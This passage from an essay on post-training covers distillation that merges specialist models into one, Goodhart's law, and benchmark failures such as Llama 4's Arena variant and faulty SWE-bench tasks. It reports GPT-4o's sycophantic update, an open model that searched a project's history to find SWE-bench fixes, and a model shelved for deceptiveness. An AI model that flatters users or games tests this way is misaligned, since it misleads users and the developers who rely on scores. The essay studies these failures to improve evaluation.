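5. Make each token more likely in the student if the specialist gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the specialist gives it a lower one. Repeat with prompts from all the domains.

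The direction and size of each adjustment depend on this quantity:

signal for a token = log(probability under the specialist / probability under the student)

If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the specialist gives it 40%, the signal is log 2, or about +0.7. If the specialist gives it only 2%, the signal is about −2.3.

Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one score for an entire answer, which can be thousands of tokens long. Distillation gives a signal for every token, so the student can learn more from each answer. When the student practices on its own answers, it also gets corrections after its own mistakes. A model that only copies the specialist's answers rarely sees such mistakes, so it gets little practice recovering from them.

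For skills where Xiaomi had no better specialist, it used an earlier version of the student as the teacher. This is meant to stop those skills from drifting while the others improve.

According to Interconnects, DeepSeek arrived at the method in two steps. For V3.2, released in December 2025, it trained six specialists, fine-tuned a general model on their answers, and finished with mixed reinforcement learning. For V4, released in April 2026, it trained more than ten specialists and merged them into one model by distillation.

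*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that V4's student learned to match the specialist's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each step, not just the one the student had written. NVIDIA tried something similar and got consistently worse results on some agentic benchmarks, so developers don't yet agree on the details.

For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA also used more than ten specialists, but it merged them in two rounds. After the first round, it trained more specialists starting from the merged model. The second round combined these with specialists from the first.

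A laboratory may have far more evaluations than even a broad recipe has specialists. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists about a dozen areas, including search, safety and knowing when not to answer. Twelve specialists form only 66 pairs, which are much easier to manage than 19,900. But each specialist's developers still have to balance all the benchmarks in their domain.

### How much of a specialist's gain survives

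NVIDIA calculated how much of the gap between the student and each specialist the merge closed:

recovery = (student after merging − student before) / (specialist − student before)

These are the results that *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives after both rounds:

| Benchmark | Student before | Student after | Specialist | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 172.7% |
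| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 60.3 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 116.7% |
| TauBench Telecom (customer service) | 82.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 90.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88.1% |
| GDPval (professional work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86.4% |
| OmniScience (not inventing facts) | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 79.6% |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 71.7% |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67.0% |
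| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (no tools) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 16.9% |

The student improved on every benchmark, and the median recovery was about 80%. The two figures above 100% are less impressive than they look, because those specialists started only slightly ahead of the student. On MultiChallenge the gap was three points, so a one-point change in the student's score moves the recovery by 33 percentage points. Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks, so the specialist's 5.5-point lead there was about five tasks.

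Recovery was lowest on Humanity's Last Exam. NVIDIA attributes this to the large amount of additional data this specialist had learned from, which gave it lines of reasoning that the student rarely produced. Distillation rates the student's own outputs, so it is hard to teach reasoning that almost never appears in them.

Xiaomi's results are also mixed. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* claims that its method preserves the best specialist's performance in all domains, but its own table has exceptions. On BrowseComp, the student scored 45.4 and the specialist scored 51.7. On a creative-writing test, which had no specialist, the score fell from 90.1 before the merge to 86.2 after it. The see-saw effect can thus return during the merge. Ma and colleagues also present results for this model, but their table omits both shortfalls because it covers only benchmarks with specialists trained by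 reinforcement learning.

### Why some specialists merge badly

NVIDIA's teams developed the student and the specialists in parallel, and many of the specialists were trained on their own fine-tuning data. These specialists merged poorly at first. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* suggests that models trained on different data learn to reason and write differently. The student's answers are then unlike what the specialist would write, so the specialist's probabilities become a poor guide to which tokens are good.

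NVIDIA's remedy was a warm-up in which the student briefly fine-tuned on some of the specialists' data before the merge:

| Benchmark | Student before | Merged without warm-up | Merged with warm-up | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (no tools) | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The warm-up made a large difference on the two agentic benchmarks. But NVIDIA doesn't report the student's scores between the warm-up and the merge, so part of the improvement may have come directly from the extra fine-tuning.

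Ma and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatched teacher more directly by replacing their mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger model from the same Qwen family, leaving everything else unchanged. The student's score on the 2026 AIME contest fell from 54.5 before distillation to 51.6, whereas learning from the original specialist had raised it to 65.3. In a variant that matched the probabilities of the specialist's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.4. The student's scores in software engineering hardly changed. A team therefore can't choose teachers by their benchmark scores alone.

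Even with a matched starting point, the student can fall short of its specialists. In *Open-MOPD* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter student did so although every prompt went to the correct specialist, and the gap was much larger in some domains than in others. One cause is that domains with longer answers get more weight if the training method adds up the signal over all tokens. Suppose half the prompts ask for mathematical solutions of 20,000 tokens and half for chat replies of 500 tokens. Mathematics would then have about 98% of the weight.

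It is also unclear how much of the success comes from training the student on its own answers. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compared four distillation methods on several small models. When the teachers came from the same model as the student, no method was consistently best, and training the student on its own answers preserved its other skills only 1.1 points better than ordinary fine-tuning did. With larger teachers, fine-tuning on their answers transferred more of the target skills but did more damage to the others.

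### Models built with other recipes

Developers have also built strong models without this kind of merge. Interconnects describes three examples from 2026:

- For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft trained three specialists, fine-tuned one model on their answers, and finished with more reinforcement learning.
- For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI followed fine-tuning with joint reinforcement learning on text and images across several domains.
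- For GLM-5, Z.ai used successive stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic tasks and general use.

GLM-5's training recipe still had to deal with interference. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) reports that the recipe uses distillation between stages to integrate or recover skills that fade as training continues.

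Even a single company may use different recipes for different models. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA merged specialists to make Super but not Lightning. These examples don't show which recipe is best, because the models also differ in size, data and computing power. Lambert adds that some recipes may be more alike than their published descriptions suggest.

### Who owns a target, and who decides?

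The experiments above measure interference between skills, but the evidence on how teams should organize the work is weaker because it consists of accounts from people who have done it.

In Interconnects, Lambert advises keeping the core modeling team small even as the company grows. A company can easily add people to collect data or build evaluations, he says, but enlarging the group that makes the final architecture and data decisions "seems impossible". That group may be tempted to include somebody's work just so that the person has contributed, or to give in to teams that force their way into an important project. He also warns against letting senior directors block a release until they get the results they want in their own areas. If every target had an owner with that power, the company would in effect be following the rule that no score may drop, and would reject almost every change.

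Ross Taylor, who worked on Galactica and Llama at Meta, argues in Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI* that politics limits most major language-model projects more than a lack of talent does. In the same conversation, Lambert mentions rumors that middle managers at Meta wanted their data in Llama 4 to help them win promotion, though he doubts that most laboratories run their leading projects that way.

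Training specialist models lets each team have its own domain, evaluations and methods. Ma and colleagues argue that teams can then work in parallel, and that only one team has to start again if a run fails. These advantages are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much time they save.

At NVIDIA, teams that worked in parallel produced specialists that were hard to merge. The teams could avoid this by starting from the same model and using similar fine-tuning data, but they would lose some of their independence. Lambert writes in Interconnects that keeping the specialists compatible could become an organizational nightmare. He also says that post-training Olmo 3 was about as complex as Ai2 could manage, which is partly why the recipe stayed simple.

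Someone must also decide how much weight each specialist gets. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes one merge that gave 30% to an alignment specialist, 20% to each of three vision and video specialists, and 10% to the student's own earlier version. A team responsible for one domain has a reason to ask for a larger share, so the people who decide need to be responsible for the whole model, like the integration team that Dubois describes at OpenAI.

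The integration team also needs to judge the other teams by the gains that reach the final model. NVIDIA's best coding specialist was 5.0 points ahead of the student on LiveCodeBench, but the merged model gained only 1.6. To find out what a specialist contributes, the integration team could repeat the merge without it and compare all the scores. This would take a dozen extra merges for a dozen specialists, but it would give the team evidence for leaving out any that don't help.

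## What goes wrong when one evaluation steers development?

Lambert warns in Interconnects that maximizing a model's score on one evaluation hampers or blocks progress in other areas. A team may be tempted to do this because it is so hard to improve one model on many targets.

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. The better-known version is: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

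Suppose a test score is the sum of a model's real skill and the effect of some habits that help only on this test, such as a preferred answer format, and that the two are unrelated. Among models that nobody has tuned to the test, skill has a standard deviation of 10 points and the effect of the habits has one of 2 points. The correlation between score and skill is then 0.98. Now suppose every developer tunes for the test. The leading models end up with similar skill, with a standard deviation of only 2 points, but some developers have taught the habits better than others, so the standard deviation of their effect rises to 4 points. The correlation falls to 0.45, which makes the score a poor guide to which model is better, even though the questions haven't changed.

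A single target can mislead a team in four ways:

- Effort moves away from abilities that the evaluation doesn't measure.
- Training adapts the model to the test's format, style or particular questions.
- The test is faulty, so correct answers fail or wrong ones pass.
- The measure rewards something that users don't want.

If a test contains faulty questions, a team that keeps raising its score on the test will eventually have solved most of the sound ones, and further gains will have to come from the faulty ones. Goodhart's law doesn't explain the faults themselves, which exist whether or not anyone aims at the test.

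Lambert warns that focusing on one evaluation can draw effort away from other abilities. Tülu 3 gives some evidence for this, since the reinforcement-learning runs with the best GSM8K or IFEval scores tended to do worse on other evaluations. The best-known failures at large companies mostly happened in other ways.

### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the first Llama 4 models on 5 April. The launch message, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduces, reported a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena (then widely known as Chatbot Arena), the website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

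Three days later, the website's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental version for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). They released more than 2,000 of that version's head-to-head results and added the downloadable version to the site. The Decoder reports that the downloadable version ranked 32nd, but cautions that the gaps between scores are small.

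The main mechanism here is adaptation to the test. Voters usually judge a short exchange, and The Decoder suggests that Meta may have tuned the experimental version to give the detailed, well-structured answers they like. Meta may also have neglected other abilities. The Arena limits prompts to 12,000 characters, so it can't test long documents. Meta advertised a 10-million-token context for one of its Llama 4 models, yet The Decoder reports that the models struggled on long-context tasks. An Arena score couldn't have revealed this weakness, though that doesn't show that chasing votes caused it.

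Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, the published table resembled a list of the best scores from several models, and one model might not be able to match them all.

A rule that every published score must come from the released model would have prevented this. Adding more benchmarks wouldn't have helped, because Meta was already reporting many, and a company that picks a separate variant for each benchmark gains more as the number of benchmarks grows.

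### How much can private testing raise an Arena score?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer can put unreleased models on the Arena under false names, collect votes, and publish only the score of the model it likes best. By sampling the site's votes between January and March 2025, the researchers found 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for models that read images. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboards.

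Choosing the best of 27 variants, like choosing among many checkpoints, raises the score partly through luck. To measure this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models in between. Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlap. They do, and two equal models would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. But a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from such chance differences. With this much noise, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high on average.

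The size of the effect is still in dispute. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. Arena objects that the size of the gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the bias fades as new users vote on the published model.

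New votes will remove luck from a model's score but not adaptation to what voters like. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, a barely statistically significant gap, with nine models in between. If voters prefer one version, it will keep its lead however many people vote. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That is fair if a typical Arena vote reflects what the model developer's users need. However, a sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer, and the site's visitors lean toward software developers.

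Developers whose models are on the site also receive many of its prompts. In January 2025, 7.3% of the previous month's prompts turned up again word for word. To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of the same size. They tested the results on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts from the Arena that a language model grades, using Llama 3.1 8B as the opponent:

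| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9 |

Arena points out that ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show how far a model would rise on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues defend using ArenaHard by citing a 98.6% correlation between it and the leaderboard. However, that correlation comes from comparing different models, and it may be weaker among variants of one model.

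The researchers conclude from the MMLU column that the gains are specific to the Arena. I would be more cautious, because MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which few people would expect chat data to improve, and the mixture with the most Arena data lost less than the one with 30%. Testing chat ability with other prompts and judges would have been a better check.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. It promised to state that every developer may test several variants. If a developer tests more than ten in parallel, the site will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. By September 2025, the LMArena policy allowed only generally available models on the leaderboard, which addresses the mismatch in the Llama 4 case. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every private score as well. Willison was disappointed that the site's first response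 didn't deal with selective publication, which he thinks encourages companies to game the ranking.

### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

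According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A team can miss this kind of interaction when it tests changes one at a time.

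Before launch, OpenAI had these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Experienced staff using the model | Some said that it "felt" slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the launch process |

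OpenAI's researchers had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for its models' behavior discouraged it. But the hands-on testers hadn't been told to look for it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

Here the measure rewarded something users didn't want. A person may approve of a flattering answer in the moment and still be worse off for it. A community-forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), repeats OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

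However, OpenAI relied on several measures for the launch rather than a single score. These measures agreed, but they were less independent than they looked. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on votes of the same kind, so a good result in the test was weak evidence that the change had helped people. The automated evaluations were more independent, but they didn't measure the behavior that had gone wrong.

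A larger suite would have helped only if it had included a test of sycophancy and OpenAI had given that test enough weight. A suite of 200 evaluations is more likely to include such a test. But OpenAI would have needed to make it a guardrail, because a drop in one diagnostic score among 200 might not have stopped the launch.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It now gives more weight to hands-on testing and, for some updates, runs an early trial with volunteers. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, partly because the model was more deceptive, is consistent with the new policy.

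The account leaves out how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. Their doubts about this one were a strong warning if they rarely object, but meant little if they object to every second model. A laboratory could measure how well its testers' judgments predict problems by recording them before each launch and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

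SWE-bench gives a model a description of a real software problem and the code as it was before the fix. The model must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. In 2024, OpenAI hired engineers to check 1,699 of these tasks, with three people reviewing each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark became a standard part of model releases.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious problems in 59.4% of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

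OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on whose public tasks the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The two audits chose their samples differently:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
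|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 public tasks |
| Tasks that people reviewed | 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently | 286 that an automated filter flagged after screening the benchmark |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | Five engineers per task, and separately AI agents with a researcher making the final judgment |
| Tasks judged faulty | About 82 | 249 by the engineers, 200 by the agents and researcher |
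| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | 34% or 27% |

The 59.4% therefore applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, among which faulty tasks are naturally common, and not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. Across the whole benchmark, SWE-bench Pro appears to have a larger share of faulty tasks than SWE-bench Verified. Both counts could be too low, because nobody reviewed the other 362 tasks in SWE-bench Verified or the 445 that the filter passed in SWE-bench Pro.

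Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a model that fixes the problem but gives its function another name fails. Other tests checked for fixes that the task didn't ask for. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

If the 82 faulty tasks were all impossible, no model could score above 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best model had already scored 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points. For one of them, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter the tests required. A team comparing checkpoints near the top of this benchmark could end up selecting the one that has memorized the most about these projects.

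OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models (one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) about the tasks, over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. This is good evidence that some of the material was in their training data, though OpenAI doesn't estimate what share of their scores came from it.

SWE-bench has faulty tasks, and agents can also adapt to the test by exploiting its set-up. According to Lambert, one open model searched the project's history for the fix that was later made in 24% of its attempts.

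The SWE-bench Pro results contain a similar puzzle. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks, but by the agents' count only 531 are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some tests accept incomplete fixes, but the agents found only about 30 tasks with this fault, so the model also passed at least about 26 tasks with other faults. It may have guessed what the tests required, or seen the original fix. A "broken" task is evidently one whose result is unreliable, even if the task can be passed.

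More coding benchmarks would have reduced the damage, because a team gains little from faulty tasks in a benchmark that has little weight. But the benchmarks need to come from different sources. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both consist of tasks made from changes to existing software projects, and the original developers wrote many of the tests to check one particular change. Two benchmarks built this way can give similar results because they share flaws. OpenAI now wants benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing models.

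### The case for a single target

A common target helps people settle arguments. If ten researchers agree that a coding score is what matters this month, they can test ideas separately and compare them without first negotiating how much a point on a mathematics score is worth. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues credit public benchmarks with coordinating work across the field in this way. For example, models saturated GLUE within a year of its launch.

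A team with one target can also measure it well. Lambert argues that the real value of a good internal evaluation is statistical power, because less noise helps a laboratory choose between training runs. Instead of running 20 evaluations once each, a team might use the same compute to run the one that matters 20 times.

Lambert strongly favors focus. He says in Interconnects that the hardest part of a training project is often keeping everyone working on a single output for a long time, isolated from the company's other goals. That output is a model rather than a test score, so a team can keep this focus while judging the model by several measures.

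Scores rise quickly on the benchmarks that developers aim at, but some of the rise may come from adaptation to the test, so it is hard to say how much a single target speeds up real progress. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studies a legitimate form of this adaptation, in which developers who expect multiple-choice questions train on similar questions but not on the benchmark's own. Newer models beat older ones on MMLU and GSM8K even when both had used the same amount of compute in pretraining. That advantage largely disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same data for each task.

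Much of the apparent progress came from training on examples similar to the task, so a team comparing base models by their raw scores could have chosen the wrong one. But such training does make a model better at the task, and it is sensible for a company whose customers want exactly that task done.

A team can also game a broad suite, for example by working on whichever benchmarks are easiest to raise. Truong and colleagues draw on an economic model by Ederer and colleagues (2018) that suggests a defense. A manager announces two possible sets of weights for judging the work and says that one will be chosen at random. Workers who dislike risk then have a reason to spread their effort over everything in both sets. The manager benefits most when the workers know better than the manager which measures are easiest for them to raise, as specialist teams in a laboratory often do. But the model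 assumes that workers can't predict the weights, and teams that work together for years might learn to.

Optimizing for a single target seems safest when it is temporary. The Tülu 3 team, for example, built single-skill data mixtures only as a step toward a model that it judged on all twelve scores.

### Held-out tests wear out

A held-out evaluation can show that a model has adapted to a development test, as IFEval-OOD did for Tülu 3, but it stops being held out once the team changes the training in response to a disappointing score on it.

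A rough limit on the damage comes from counting. Suppose the team learns only whether each new model passed or failed the held-out test. After k answers, it could have followed up to 2ᵏ different paths, each leading to a different final model. For a test with n independent questions, the final model's score will, with at least 95% probability, be within this distance of its true value:

error = √((ln 40 + k × ln 2) / (2n))

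With 500 questions, the limit is 6 points if the team never consulted the test before the end, 10 points after 10 pass-or-fail answers, and 27 points after 100. These are worst cases, in which the team's choices happen to exploit every answer as fully as possible. Exact scores reveal more than pass or fail, so the limit grows faster when the team sees them.

In practice, repeated use can do much less harm. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one and 11 to 14 on the other, but models that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one. The paper attributes the fall to slightly harder images rather than to repeated use of the test. With language models, there is an additional risk that the training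 data may contain the test itself.

That can happen without anyone looking at the score. Interconnects describes a popular dataset of synthetic prompts in which a language model had reproduced passages from an evaluation, with matches of up to 13 words. In another case, OpenAI published a training dataset that included test problems from MATH, because it wasn't using them as a test. Others who trained on the data then unintentionally cheated on MATH.

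A laboratory can keep a held-out test useful for longer by giving it to someone outside the training team, who reports only whether the gap between its score and the development score is unusually large. But a held-out test rarely stays useful for more than one project, because once a team has published and discussed the results, they will influence its plans for the next model.

### Private and rotating tests

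Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's questions private while publishing its design, including what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. College entrance exams such as the SAT work roughly like this. But an applicant can remember only a few questions, while testing a model through a company's online service means sending the company every question in full. The company can store them and may later train on them. A laboratory avoids this problem when it tests its own model on its own computers, but not when it runs the same test on a competitor's model for comparison.

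Keeping a benchmark private also makes its errors harder to find. OpenAI's reviewers could identify the faulty SWE-bench tasks because they could read the descriptions, the tests and the original fixes. Outsiders can't do that with a private benchmark, and they may have reason to distrust the organization that runs it, especially if it also sells services to the companies it ranks.

Another option is to replace the questions regularly, which helps against memorization. Truong and colleagues cite a check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Rewriting existing problems with new numbers takes less work. But new questions don't stop a model from adapting to a style. The Arena gets new prompts every day, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can still overfit to the formats and subjects popular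 there.

Rotating the questions also adds noise, so a team that does it every month has to run its current best model on each new set.

### Using the model before release

None of these safeguards would have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because keeping a test private or held out doesn't help if it measures the wrong skills. The people who used the model came closest to catching it. Similarly, Lambert reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in the same week of February 2026, had almost the same benchmark scores, and that people found the differences that mattered by working with the models for longer.

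Hands-on testing by a few dozen people will miss rare failures, the testers may share the same tastes, and their general impressions are hard to weigh against a table of scores. These impressions are more useful if the team turns them into a measurement before deciding whether to launch. When some of OpenAI's testers said that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, the company could have asked them for examples, written a hundred similar prompts, and compared the old and new versions' answers. The prompts might have described a bad business plan or an angry grievance against a friend. If the new version praised the plan or encouraged the anger much more often than the old one, OpenAI would have had the missing evaluation before the launch.
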